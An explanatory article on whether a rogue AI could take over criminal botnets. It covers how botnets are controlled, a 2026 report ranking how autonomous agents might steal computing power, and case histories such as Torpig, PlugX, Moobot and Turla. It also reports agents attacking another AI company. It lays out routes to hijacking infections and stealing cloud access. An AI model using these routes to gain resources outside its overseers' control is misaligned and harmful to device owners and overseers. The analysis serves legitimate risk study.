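# Could a rogue AI take over existing criminal botnets instead of building its own?

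## What botnets are and what a rogue AI could want from one

A botnet is a group of infected devices that one person or group, called the operator, can control remotely. The devices may be office computers, phones, home routers, security cameras or cheap TV streaming boxes. Each one runs malware, which is software installed without the owner's consent, and the malware carries out whatever instructions it receives. Most owners never find out, because the device keeps working normally.

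Botnets vary widely in size. FritzFrog, discovered in 2020, had breached at least 500 company and government servers. Waledac, which Microsoft took down in 2010, ran on an estimated 70,000 to 90,000 computers. Cutwail had perhaps 1.5 to 2 million computers in June 2009 and could send 74 billion spam emails a day, close to half of the world's spam.

Whoever built a botnet has already found vulnerable devices, broken into them and set up a way to send them commands. A newcomer who could take over the botnet would skip much of this work. Whether an AI system acting on its own might do so depends on what infected devices are useful for and how hard they are to take from the criminal who controls them.

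### How operators give orders and make money

In the simplest arrangement, every infected device contacts a control server for commands. This is easy to set up, but anyone who seizes the server, or the domain names that lead to it, can cut the operator off. Microsoft did roughly that to the Waledac botnet when it won a court order suspending 277 domain names. Operators of larger botnets often add layers of intermediate machines, so that few of the infected devices ever contact the control server directly.

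A peer-to-peer botnet has no central control server. The infected devices pass orders to one another, so losing any one of them matters little, but orders take longer to spread and the botnet is harder to coordinate. (Waledac could work either peer-to-peer or through a central server.) A peer-to-peer botnet still has an operator, and because orders can arrive from any neighbouring device, the malware needs a way to distinguish the operator's orders from anyone else's. This is typically a digital signature that only the operator can produce. Whether an outsider can hijack the botnet depends largely on how well the operator implemented this check.

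Spam was the main source of income for botnet operators in the 2000s. Kelihos, a botnet of about 45,000 computers that researchers discovered around December 2010, could send an estimated 4 billion messages a day, and its operators also stole bitcoins. Other operators flood websites with traffic until they stop working, collect passwords and bank details, or mine cryptocurrency on their victims' processors, as FritzFrog's did. Some rent the whole botnet out to other criminals. Some sell residential proxies, which are home internet connections that strangers relay their traffic through, often without the owner's knowledge. These uses draw on different resources, which matters if the customer is an AI. Only mining makes much use of the devices' computing power, while the rest use their connections, addresses and stored data.

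### What makes an AI rogue

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any human operator. An AI model that manages a botnet at a criminal's direction is therefore not rogue, however much harm it does. It becomes rogue if the criminal can no longer direct it or switch it off. Officials have not settled on a common definition of "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differ on the range of outcomes it covers.

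A March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could run whole hacking campaigns unsupervised, describes three ways an operator might lose control of one. The agent's goals may diverge from the operator's, an adversary may redirect it, or many agents may interact in unforeseen ways. To meet the report's definition, a system must be able to match the work of ten experienced hackers over several months with a budget of up to $1 million. Based on recent trends, the report gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such a system becomes feasible, but warns that the trends might not hold. Such systems may become feasible sooner. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute, found that some 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company over six days in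 July 2026.

### Four uses for an infected device

The most obvious thing a rogue AI could use a botnet for is computing power. Before a machine can run a trained AI model to produce output, which is called inference, it has to load the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. For the larger open-weight models, which anyone can download, this file takes up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than any router or TV box can load. A gaming PC with a strong graphics card can run a small model.

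A hijacked device needs hardly any computing power to be useful for its network address. Websites screen visitors partly by address, and traffic from a data centre tends to arouse more suspicion than traffic from a family home. An AI could run on a server elsewhere and send its traffic through the connection of a household that had bought an infected TV box, as customers of residential proxy services already do.

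An infected device can also give access to other systems. A laptop may hold an employee's saved passwords, have trusted access to a company network, or be logged in to a cloud provider where the company rents computers by the hour. Criminals already use stolen cloud logins to mine cryptocurrency and use paid AI services at the account holder's expense. So one laptop with the right access can lead to far more computing power than it contains, and more than a very large number of routers would supply.

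The last use is to make money, which an AI could in principle do with a botnet in the same ways criminals do, and then spend the proceeds on rented computers. But botnet income mostly depends on other people, such as the customers who order spam or attacks and the intermediaries who turn stolen accounts into spendable funds. An AI that took over the devices would not automatically gain the business relationships with these people.

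Whether a rogue AI would benefit from a botnet depends on which botnet it is and what the AI wants it for, because a botnet that is excellent for one of these purposes may be useless for another. A million TV boxes provide plenty of IP addresses but very little computing power for running AI models. A dozen office computers might give the AI access to a data centre, even if few of their addresses are worth having.

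### Where botnets rank as a source of computing power

The March 2026 report compares ways an autonomous agent might obtain computing power. It rates buying cloud computing on demand and stealing the credentials to existing cloud accounts as the easiest, and does not rank botnets near the top.

Buying computing power requires money and, at the large providers, getting past identity checks. The report cites a test in which AI agents could often navigate providers' sites but struggled with those checks. Smaller marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency require less of customers but have less to sell. One advertised hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, which data centres use for AI, but the big cloud companies have far more. Stealing credentials requires no seller and uses hacking skills that such an agent would have by definition. The right account can provide a very large amount of computing power,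 but its owner or the provider can quickly revoke access.

The report places long-term contracts with cloud providers and the purchase of physical chips among the harder options. The contracts require a vetted company and credit checks, while the chips require capital and people to install them. Owning the chips would give the agent the most control, but it would also make the agent dependent on human helpers, who might get suspicious or steal the hardware.

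The same comparison includes large botnets as another form of theft. Such a botnet would run inference on many PCs with usable graphics processors, such as gamers' machines, much as criminals already use them to mine cryptocurrency. The writers expect problems with uneven hardware and slow, inconsistent throughput, and they found only limited theoretical work on the idea.

Botnets are less suited to running a large language model than to mining cryptocurrency. Mining divides into independent pieces, so a slow computer doesn't hold up a fast one, and if an owner switches one off, the rest carry on. A large language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model is too big for one machine, the machines sharing it have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so one slow connection or one owner switching off a PC can delay them all. A botnet could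 avoid this by running a small model whole on each capable PC, but for most purposes many copies of a weak model are no substitute for one strong model.

The ranking doesn't rule botnets out, because it is a judgement about feasibility and nobody has tested the sources against one another. It does suggest that an agent able to break into computers at scale would do better to search them for cloud logins than to run itself on them.

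### The argument over how much rogue agents could get

Researchers had been disputing the quantities for two years by then, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum used by people who work on AI risk. In May 2024, Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the field was neglecting the danger of AI systems that copy themselves from machine to machine and adapt as they go. If a suitable chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, Segerie reasoned, an AI that can reliably earn more than that can pay for itself and then for a copy. The copy can do the same, so the number of copies grows exponentially. Segerie expected growth to level off at some point, but thought the population might by then be almost impossible to eradicate.

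In the main reply, a critic accepted most of the mechanism but argued that it would have little effect. Rogue agents would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to fend off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would attract the police. The critic conceded that the crimes themselves might be hard to prevent, but thought governments could fairly easily stop the agents from using the proceeds to pay for computing power. The critic believed that superintelligent systems could overcome all these obstacles, but not systems of roughly human ability.

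Others in the thread doubted that blocking the purchases would be easy, because many capable chips were in places nobody tracked. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. Another suggested that a rogue AI good enough at hacking might have more computing power than the AI companies, since it could steal from most of the internet while the companies stayed within the law.

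That last suggestion is the one relevant to botnets, but it treats all computers as equivalent. A rough calculation from the same discussion shows why that is a mistake. The person who did it assumed a hypothetical ten-terabyte model split across twenty servers, each with eight data-centre chips, and linked at a gigabyte per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre. They estimated that this setup would produce perhaps 15,000 tokens a second, with the chips at 20 to 25 per cent of their capacity, and called the connection speed "borderline". Infected home devices lack such chips and usually have much slower connections.

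By the end of the debate, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The most careful defender of the worry argued only that human-level rogue AIs would be difficult to shut down completely, and explicitly did not claim that rogue AIs would get even 5 per cent of the world's AI chips. The critic had mainly denied that rogue AIs could compete.

The dispute revived in 2026, when AI systems had become much better at hacking. A sceptical new post on the forum argued that hardware that can run a leading model is so valuable that its owners watch it, notice when someone steals it, and wipe and restart it, so weaker agents would be left with less valuable hardware. A commenter elsewhere argued that access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could have made someone rich in 2011, but a business built on it today would immediately lose to rivals with better models. The commenter expected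 a rogue AI running a small model to have the same problem earning money.

The replies pointed to the many devices that owners do not monitor. Small models now run on a decent graphics card, and an agent that steals computing power avoids an expense that defenders have to pay. One security practitioner estimated that two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled targeted attack for more than a few weeks, even allowing for the fact that clients tend to call when they are already in trouble. The sceptics answered that defenders would have stronger models and would fix the vulnerabilities. That depends on how quickly neglected devices get repaired, and the existence of botnets suggests that many are not repaired quickly.

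A further objection to the idea that an AI could easily take over idle machines came up in a separate 2026 thread. If hacked graphics cards become useful for running capable agents, human criminals will want them too, and will probably get them first because they have the tools and experience.

### Getting devices that somebody else infected

In that case the devices most worth having would come with an operator attached. A newcomer can deal with that operator in four ways.

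| Way | What the newcomer does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Gains command of the devices through the malware already on them | The operator's server, passwords or keys, or a flaw in the operator's system |
| Displacement | Removes a rival's malware from a device and installs its own | A working way into each device |
| Inheritance | Gains command of devices whose operator has abandoned them | Something the operator let go of, such as an expired domain name |
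| Renting | Pays the operator for the use of the devices | Money, and an operator willing to sell |

Displacement, in which a newcomer replaces another operator's malware with its own, only partly counts as using an existing botnet. The newcomer has to break into each device again, and the earlier infection helps mainly as evidence that the device was weak. It may even hinder the newcomer, since some operators fix the vulnerability they used to get in. A takeover avoids this work because whoever holds the operator's keys gets every device at once. But the operator has every reason to guard those keys, and may still have another way back in.

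Renting a botnet takes the least technical skill, and the seller doesn't need to know or care whether the customer is a human or an AI. It also gives the customer the least control, because the operator keeps command of the botnet, can see at least some of what the customer does, and can end the arrangement at any time. Renting may be enough for an AI that only needs network addresses, but it is a poor way to keep an AI model running for a long time.

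Inheriting an abandoned botnet looks like the easiest of the four options, because no operator is left to resist. The malware keeps running after its operator loses interest or goes to prison, and the infected devices keep trying to reach a server that no longer responds. Anyone who manages to answer in that server's place may gain control of the devices, but defenders look for the same openings and often get there first with their own server, known as a sinkhole.

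## Torpig and abandoned networks: outsiders who gained control

The fullest public account of outsiders taking over a working botnet is *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues. The botnet, Torpig, stole bank logins and card numbers from Windows PCs, and its operators were still running it when the group, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control in early 2009. Over ten days, the group saw more than 180,000 infections and collected almost 70 gigabytes of data, including a great deal that the malware had stolen, before the operators regained control.

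### Why Torpig was open to outsiders

Each machine infected with Torpig used the date to calculate a list of domain names. It tried them in order until a server gave a valid answer, then took its instructions from that server. This let Torpig's operators register another name from the list if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) suspended the one they were using.

But every machine calculated the same list of domain names, so anyone who reverse-engineered the malware could work out which names it would try in the weeks ahead. The operators could have protected themselves by buying those names early, when a domain cost about $5 to $10 a year, but they mostly didn't. The Santa Barbara group found that the names for the three weeks from 25 January 2009 were still for sale, and bought them.

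Torpig had no digital signature or comparable check to verify whose server it had reached, so infected machines accepted any server that replied in the right format. With such a check in place, owning the domain names would have achieved little. Working out the format took skill, although other researchers had already broken the weak obfuscation on Torpig's traffic at the end of 2008.

Both weaknesses were mistakes that a more careful operator could avoid. Newer versions of Conficker, a worm of the same period, generated 50,000 domain names a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering all of them would cost between $91 million and $183 million a year, while generating the extra names cost Conficker's creators next to nothing. An outsider who wants a particular botnet therefore can't count on taking it over as cheaply as Torpig.

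### Ten days in control

The group turned on its servers on 19 January, six days early, and 359 machines made contact at once, probably because their clocks were wrong. The rest began arriving on the 25th. On 31 January a registrar suspended one of the group's domains after an abuse complaint. The group used a spare it had bought through a different registrar until it got the first one back. If its servers had stopped giving valid replies, the machines would have gone back to the criminals, who held domains further down the list.

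On 4 February, eleven days before the researchers' domain names were due to run out, the operators took Torpig back through Mebroot, a second piece of malware on the same machines. Mebroot started before the operating system and installed, updated and removed other malware, including Torpig. It had its own control servers and much stronger encryption, and the researchers never had access to it. Mebroot's operators used it to send out a new version of Torpig that calculated different domain names, and the machines stopped contacting the researchers.

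The researchers had taken over the part of the botnet that gathered stolen data, but the criminals still controlled what software the machines ran. The researchers could have used Torpig's server to send the machines new settings, such as a different list of banks to target. A hostile outsider would presumably have done so, but Mebroot's operators could still have replaced Torpig at any time. The operators also kept infecting machines, and the researchers estimated that 49,294 new ones joined the botnet during the takeover.

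The reason the criminals took ten days to respond is still unclear. In the lecture *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do*, Kemmerer (2013), one of the researchers, called this the biggest question. Kemmerer also recalled that the researchers had worried about retaliation, most realistically a flood of traffic aimed at their servers. An outsider can't count on having ten days, because the operators could have sent the same update on the first day.

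The researchers did little with their control. Their servers sent every machine the same bare acknowledgement. They considered sending an empty settings file, which might have stopped Torpig from imitating bank websites, but feared unforeseen effects on critical computers such as a hospital server. They returned stolen data to banks with help from the FBI. This was awkward because, as Kemmerer explained, nobody can cold-call a bank and offer it a file of its customers' details. The researchers needed introductions from people the banks trusted.

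*Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) described the botnet as "virtually unscathed" in November 2009, with roughly 50,000 infected machines online at a time and peaks of 80,000. Several months after the takeover, the operators had given Torpig the same strong encryption as Mebroot, which made their server harder to imitate. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a response to their work or a routine update. Sean Brady of the security company RSA had already said, in Dark Reading's *Researchers Take Over Dangerous Botnet*, that publishing the research gave the criminals a road map for repairs.

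### What the machines had to offer

In ten days, Torpig sent the researchers login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, 1,660 card numbers, and nearly 300,000 username and password pairs for websites. Using a security company's rough price list for stolen data, Stone-Gross and colleagues valued the bank accounts and cards at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The range is wide because a stolen bank account could sell for anywhere from $10 to $1,000.

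Torpig's operators seem to have had buyers already. The malware carried twelve different labels, and the researchers thought each one most likely stood for a customer who paid for the data from a share of the machines. Someone who took over the server would not have gained those customers.

Torpig could also relay strangers' traffic through its victims' connections, and outsiders could directly reach about a fifth of the machines. The researchers checked the 10,000 most active addresses against a well-known spam blocklist and found only about 2.5 per cent of them listed, so most would not have raised suspicion on a website that screened its visitors. Of the roughly 78,000 machines whose connection type they could identify, about 17,000 were on corporate networks and offered a possible way into those companies.

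### Counting addresses and counting machines

The researchers also had a rare chance to check how large a botnet was. Defenders usually can't identify individual infected machines, so they count the internet addresses that contact a control server. But each machine infected with Torpig sent an identifier, usually based on its hard disk, along with details such as its operating system version. From these the researchers counted 182,914 machines. They then removed 114 that seemed to belong to other researchers or to people probing the server, which left 182,800.

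Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, nearly seven for every machine. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so a PC that connects on Monday and Tuesday may look like two. One machine used 694 addresses during the ten days. These figures from Stone-Gross and colleagues show that the overcount varied widely between countries.

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
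|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |

Counted by address, Italy and Germany had the most infections, but the United States had the most infected machines. The ratio of addresses to machines depends on the practices of local internet providers and on how long the count runs, so no standard correction applies to other botnets. Addresses can also undercount machines, because computers in an office or a home often share one public address. In one group of such machines, the researchers found 9,336 behind 2,753 addresses.

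Address counts are much more reliable over short periods. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that within a single hour the number of machines was only 1.3 per cent lower than the number of addresses. About 48,500 machines made contact in an average hour. This was only about a quarter of all the infected machines, because people switch their computers off, and less than a twenty-fifth of the number of addresses recorded overall.

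Which number matters depends on what the botnet is for. Someone who wanted to run software on Torpig's machines would have had about 48,500 available at a time, so the 1.2 million figure would have been badly misleading. The larger number matters more for relaying traffic, because a connection that keeps changing its address is harder for a website to block.

### An abandoned worm for seven dollars

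The Santa Barbara group had to compete with operators who wanted their botnet back. In September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia gained control of infected computers whose operators appeared to have abandoned them. The computers carried a version of PlugX, a long-established program for controlling Windows machines remotely. This version copies itself onto USB drives and infects the next computer someone plugs the drive into. The US Justice Department says the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop it.

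This version of the worm looked for its control server at one fixed internet address, where nothing was answering any more. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that they obtained the address for $7. The hosting company that controlled it gave them a server that used it, and they were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. The security company Sophos had published the address six months earlier, so other people could have done the same if it was already available by then.

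Sekoia gained much fuller control than the Santa Barbara group had. The worm let whoever ran its server copy files and run programs, and it had no reliable way to check who that was. In their summary, Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who owned the server, or could intercept traffic to it, could send any command to the infected computers. Mebroot's operators had used a second layer of malware to take the Torpig machines back, but no operator did this to Sekoia.

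Over six months, more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on a typical day. Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet". Even the daily figure counts addresses rather than machines, and for Torpig, daily address counts were noticeably further from the number of machines than hourly counts were. According to The Record, about 15 countries accounted for more than 80 per cent of infections in a one-day snapshot, with Nigeria, India and Iran at the top.

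This botnet's malware was compiled in July 2020, and more than three years later it was still spreading through USB drives without an operator. Someone who took over the botnet would keep gaining machines without effort, but couldn't control all of them. The worm can infect computers that have no internet connection, and those computers can't take orders from a server. Sekoia also held only one of the four control servers that researchers had linked to the worm's variants, and didn't know the status of the other three.

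The Sekoia researchers used their server to count infections and left decisions about the infected computers to governments. A criminal in their position could have installed other malware, which might have kept working after they lost the address. Torpig's operators cut short the Santa Barbara group's control, but Sekoia was limited mainly by its own restraint. The case is therefore good evidence that someone can inherit a botnet cheaply, but weaker evidence that they could do little with it.

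### Removing PlugX

The worm included an instruction to delete itself, which Sekoia could have sent to every computer that made contact. This would not have cleaned infected USB drives, so a computer could catch the worm again the next time its owner plugged one in. Aimé and Meslay worked out a method that would also clean the drives, but only those plugged in at the time, and it involved moving and deleting files on other people's drives. They also faced a legal problem, because a private company in France would be altering computers all over the world.

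Sekoia let each country decide for itself, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". It built a website where national authorities could look up infections on their own networks and order a clean-up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infections and 22 expressed interest in cleaning them up, but only ten did so. French police and prosecutors supervised the work, which mostly relied on the simpler method. It sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses, an average of more than ten per address. Neither number is a count of cleaned machines, since several computers may have shared an address, or some may have caught the worm again.

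The United States worked with the French on its own operation. Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine successive court warrants that let it send the deletion instruction to infected US computers whenever they contacted the server. Before sending the instruction, the FBI tested that it didn't harm legitimate files. The warrants didn't allow agents to read or copy the computers' contents. The Justice Department reported that the operation had removed the worm from about 4,258 US computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

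It is hard to judge how much of the problem this solved. In the *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the FBI's request for the ninth warrant, an agent stated that at least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned fewer than a tenth as many computers, but its share of the infected machines may be higher, because addresses collected over more than a year may greatly overstate the number of machines. The agent also believed that numerous infected computers remained in December 2024, after nearly four months of deletions.

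The owners didn't know at the time that the FBI was accessing their devices, according to The Stack's *PlugX*. They learned of it afterwards through their internet providers and public notices. The FBI had argued for secrecy because early publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware and keep control of the remaining machines. So although Sekoia's researchers had described the botnet as effectively dead, the FBI still allowed that its operators might return.

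About eleven months passed between Sekoia's acquisition of the address and the first US warrant, even though a friendly party held the server throughout and could show the authorities exactly which addresses were contacting it. If a criminal or a rogue AI had held it instead, defenders would have had to notice that someone was answering the infected machines again, then take the address away, before they could start cleaning.

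### Expired domains and other people's backdoors

Outsiders can also take over hacked servers belonging to governments and universities. When hackers break into a web server, they often leave behind a web shell, a small program that lets them return and control the server through a browser. Many hackers download ready-made web shells, and some of the people who wrote these hid a second backdoor inside. Whenever a hacker used such a web shell, it quietly reported its location to a domain its author owned, so the author could take control of servers that other people had broken into.

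Some of these authors later let their domains expire. watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how the security company collected as many old web shells as it could, searched them for lapsed domains and bought more than 40. According to The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025), some cost as little as $20, so all of them may have cost around $800 in total. More than 4,000 compromised systems then connected to the domains. They included systems at Nigeria's Federal High Court, in the governments of China and Bangladesh, and at universities in Thailand, China and South Korea.

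This was looser control than Sekoia's. Many different hackers using the same tools had broken into the systems, and some of them were probably still using those systems. watchTowr Labs mostly inherited a list of break-ins. One web shell also sent the password its user had set to keep everyone else out. Others sent only their locations, so a newcomer might still have had to get past a password on each one. This gave watchTowr Labs much less control than a botnet in which one command reaches every device.

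The number of systems may also be lower than the number of compromised domains, since one server can host many websites. A single type of web shell accounted for more than 3,900 of those domains. Most of the targets appeared to be Chinese, which the company thought probably reflected which web shells it had collected. Still, a few thousand web servers could be more useful to an intruder than a larger number of home PCs, since they are usually on all day and some belong to governments.

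watchTowr Labs logged the incoming requests and sent back no instructions, so its claim that it could have commandeered the servers remains untested. Its staff were keen to stay within the law, and people who aren't have less reason to publish what they do. Published cases therefore can't show how often someone buys a lapsed domain and keeps quiet about it, though investigators have caught at least one state-backed group, Turla, making use of old infections from the Andromeda botnet.

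If a defender stops paying for a rescued domain, someone else can register it and receive traffic from any systems still trying to contact it. To avoid that, the company handed its domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes.

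## States that used criminals' infections instead of their own

Intelligence agencies have taken control of criminals' infections and used them, whereas the researchers who took over Torpig and PlugX did little with the machines. The best-documented cases involve Russia and the United States. These cases are the closest human precedents for a rogue AI that can hack, because the agencies could infect machines themselves but used someone else's infections instead.

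### Moobot

In January 2024, the FBI cut Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, off from a network of hacked home and small-office routers. Criminals had created the network by installing malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had their publicly known factory passwords. Hackers from the GRU's Unit 26165, also known as Fancy Bear, then used Moobot to put their own scripts and files on the routers. The Justice Department said this was new, because Russian intelligence had built the networks that the department had previously disrupted.

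The unit hid behind the routers' ordinary home and office internet addresses while it ran large campaigns to steal passwords from governments, armed forces and companies. The Justice Department put the network at hundreds of routers, while the head of the FBI's Boston office spoke of more than a thousand in the United States and abroad. The lower figure may cover only the American ones. The GRU chose its targets carefully, but it doesn't seem to have minded whose routers it used to attack them.

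It is unclear whether the criminals agreed to help the GRU. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said that Russian intelligence had "turned to criminal groups to help them", which suggests they did, but the rest of the Justice Department's account describes only GRU hackers using the criminals' malware. Another official said both criminals and state hackers used the botnet, so the GRU probably shared the routers with the criminals.

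With a court's permission, the FBI also used Moobot to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files from the routers, then changed their settings to block anyone from managing them over the internet. Owners could undo the change with a factory reset, but this also restored the factory password, and owners who kept that password would leave their routers open to another intruder.

Most people first heard of the network when the department announced the operation that February. A private-sector advisory and a Ukrainian government warning had described similar activity by the unit in the months before, but the department didn't explain how investigators traced these particular routers to the GRU.

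### Turla, Andromeda and Amadey

Turla, a hacking group that the US government attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), has repeatedly used other hackers' infections. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups over seven years, some criminal and some state-backed, and always for espionage.

One of these was Andromeda, a criminal botnet that dated from 2011 or earlier. According to SecurityWeek, criminals mainly used it to steal passwords and deliver other malware until a takedown in December 2017. Some copies survived on USB sticks, and CyberScoop reported that someone plugged one into a computer in Ukraine in December 2021. It carried a 2013 version of the malware, and the domain names that version used to find its control server had expired. The security company Mandiant found that a group it suspected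 to be Turla had re-registered at least three of them. The group thus inherited existing infections, as Sekoia later did by buying the PlugX address.

The group profiled the machines that contacted its servers, and in September 2022 it sent its own tools only to the ones it wanted to spy on. Mandiant was still seeing Andromeda infections in many industries, but it found these tools only in Ukraine. The published accounts focus on one Ukrainian organisation, and nobody seems to have made public a count of the machines that contacted the servers.

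Mandiant uncovered the operation the same month. MITRE's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, reports that several of the tools and tactics matched earlier Turla operations. The old infection had disguised how the group got in, but the group then installed its own software, which investigators could recognise.

In March and April 2024, Turla used Amadey, a botnet that criminals were still running. Microsoft found that the criminals usually installed cryptocurrency miners, but Turla was looking for the few devices that belonged to the Ukrainian military. It looked for signs that a device was worth pursuing, such as a connection through Starlink, the satellite internet service common among front-line units. It then ran a survey program on those devices to collect details of their files, networks and settings. It generally installed a lasting backdoor only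 if the results looked promising. In one case it also checked the logs of Microsoft's antivirus software, apparently to see whether it had detected the Amadey infection.

Microsoft couldn't tell whether Turla had paid for this access. Amadey's developers offer it as a service, so Turla may have been a customer. Or it may have got into the criminals' control panels unnoticed, as the operators of the criminal botnet Kimwolf appear to have done with another, Badbox 2.0. Turla had to direct the devices to its own separate server, which suggested to Microsoft that Turla didn't directly control Amadey's.

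Microsoft did not say how many devices there were. It noticed Turla's malware only weeks or months after the group had installed it, because several of the devices had Microsoft's antivirus switched off when they were first infected. Microsoft thought Turla had probably tried to use these devices to get into the networks of Ukrainian ministries.

### The NSA and criminals' bots

The US National Security Agency (NSA) hijacked machines on a much larger scale. *There is More Than One Way to QUANTUM*, a slide that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked to journalists, lists the agency's techniques for interfering with internet traffic. The NSA began using one of them, QUANTUMBOT, in August 2007. It found idle bots that received orders over IRC, an old chat system that many early botnet operators used, and hijacked the channel that controlled them. The agency rated the technique "highly successful"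 and said it had co-opted more than 140,000 bots.

According to the same slide, the NSA used another technique, QUANTUMINSERT, in 2010 to install spying software on 300 targets that it couldn't reach in any other way. The 140,000 figure is far larger, but the two aren't directly comparable, because co-opting a bot may have involved much less than installing spying software, and the slide gives no period for the 140,000. Still, the NSA was clearly collecting bots in bulk, whereas Turla selected only a few valuable ones.

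Documents that the German magazine Der Spiegel published in January 2015 give some idea of how the bots were used. TechCentral.ie's *NSA creates and hijacks malware* (2015) reports that the NSA monitored botnets through its own servers around the world and could add its malware to the infected computers at will. One programme, DEFIANTWARRIOR, used hijacked bots as vantage points for analysing networks, according to PCrisk. Reuters had already reported that US agencies used botnets to collect data from the machines' owners or to keep the ability to send the machines new commands.

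The newspaper Dawn described the QUANTUM slide as the first confirmation that the agency hijacked botnets, and by then the technique was more than six years old. The public learned of it from a leak, whereas Mandiant and Microsoft caught Turla by finding its malware. An intruder who took over a botnet without installing recognisable malware could presumably go unnoticed for a long time.

A rogue AI would struggle to copy the NSA's method, which depended on an unusual ability to watch and interfere with traffic in many parts of the world. It would more likely follow Turla's example and look for expired domain names, or for criminals who sell access or guard their control servers badly.

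### Was it speed, cost or cover?

None of these agencies has publicly explained why it used criminals' infections. Outsiders have suggested that doing so is quicker, cheaper or harder to trace, but the evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Speed is the least convincing reason for using another group's infections. Turla's Ukrainian victim plugged in the infected USB stick about nine months before Mandiant saw the group send its tools. In August 2024, Microsoft observed Turla using an infection that a Pakistan-based spying group had set up in March. A group in a hurry would be unlikely to wait that long for a particular machine, although the dates don't show how much time Turla itself spent on the work. Microsoft described the advantage as getting into networks of interest with relatively little effort.

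How much effort an agency saves depends on the infection. The GRU can't have saved much with Moobot, since it could have tried the routers' factory passwords itself. A later Justice Department statement describes the same unit breaking into routers itself to tamper with the system that directs internet users to websites. Turla probably saved more with Andromeda, which had been spreading on USB sticks for years and had reached some places that a newcomer would have found hard to get into.

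Turla used criminals' infections to get in, but it still wrote its own tools for spying. *STOCKSTAY Another Day* (Jones, 2026) describes a backdoor that the group has been developing since at least December 2022 and has used against Ukrainian government and military targets.

The case for cover is stronger, although any hacked router hides where an attack comes from, whoever hacked it. A criminal's infection adds further disguise because an investigator who finds familiar criminal malware may look no further. Ullrich (2024), in *Take Downs and the Rest of Us*, observed that people usually associate attacks on simple home devices with crude malware such as Mirai. An owner who found Moobot on a router would have had little reason to suspect the GRU.

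Turla could also learn from Agent.BTZ, an earlier piece of Russian USB malware. According to a Mandiant comment quoted by Security Solutions Media, it spread much further than the FSB had intended, and the unprecedented response exposed the service's operations. With Andromeda, criminals had already done the conspicuous work of spreading the malware, and Turla could still choose its victims. Microsoft also found that, on computers the Pakistani group had infected, Turla gave some of its files names similar to that group's and loaded them in the same way, possibly so that investigators would blame that group.

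One drawback of using other people's infections, Microsoft pointed out, is that the first intruder chose the victims for its own reasons, so they may not be the ones the second intruder wants. The Pakistani group suited Turla fairly well because it was also a spying operation. Turla used the group's infections to get into Afghanistan's foreign ministry and intelligence agency, and the group's servers held files it had already stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Amadey's operators infected whomever they could, so Turla had to pick out the victims it wanted.

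The first intruder may also be careless and set off an alarm, and defenders who investigate may then find the second intruder too. Microsoft expected this risk to make the approach less useful against well-protected networks.

Who owns an infected computer would matter less to a rogue AI than to a spy. An AI looking for cloud logins or a good graphics card could use almost anyone's, so a much larger share of an ordinary criminal botnet might be useful to it. Like the spy, it would risk being discovered through someone else's mistakes.

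Some apparent hijackings may have been cooperation. The security company ESET has found signs that Gamaredon, another Russian group, worked with Turla, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a group stole its access or got it from an ally. The difference matters for the comparison with an AI because a state can ask favours of groups that depend on its goodwill or fear its police.

### QTRouter and the case for building

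Chinese state hackers have relied more on networks that contractors build and maintain for them. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of domains behind two such systems. QTRouter hid where attacks came from, and QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and networks. The victims of the group that ran them included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

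That group worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a private company founded in 2018. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), the company's main customers were China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, but it also had customers outside the government. The FBI told Greig's outlet that the group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries and infected thousands of them, including home routers and security cameras.

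The most detailed official account is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military cyber unit CNMF. QScan found vulnerable devices, the company's botnet software controlled them, and QTRouter let a customer send traffic through a chain of them. A hacker in China could connect to an American target from a hacked device near it and blend in with the target's legitimate users.

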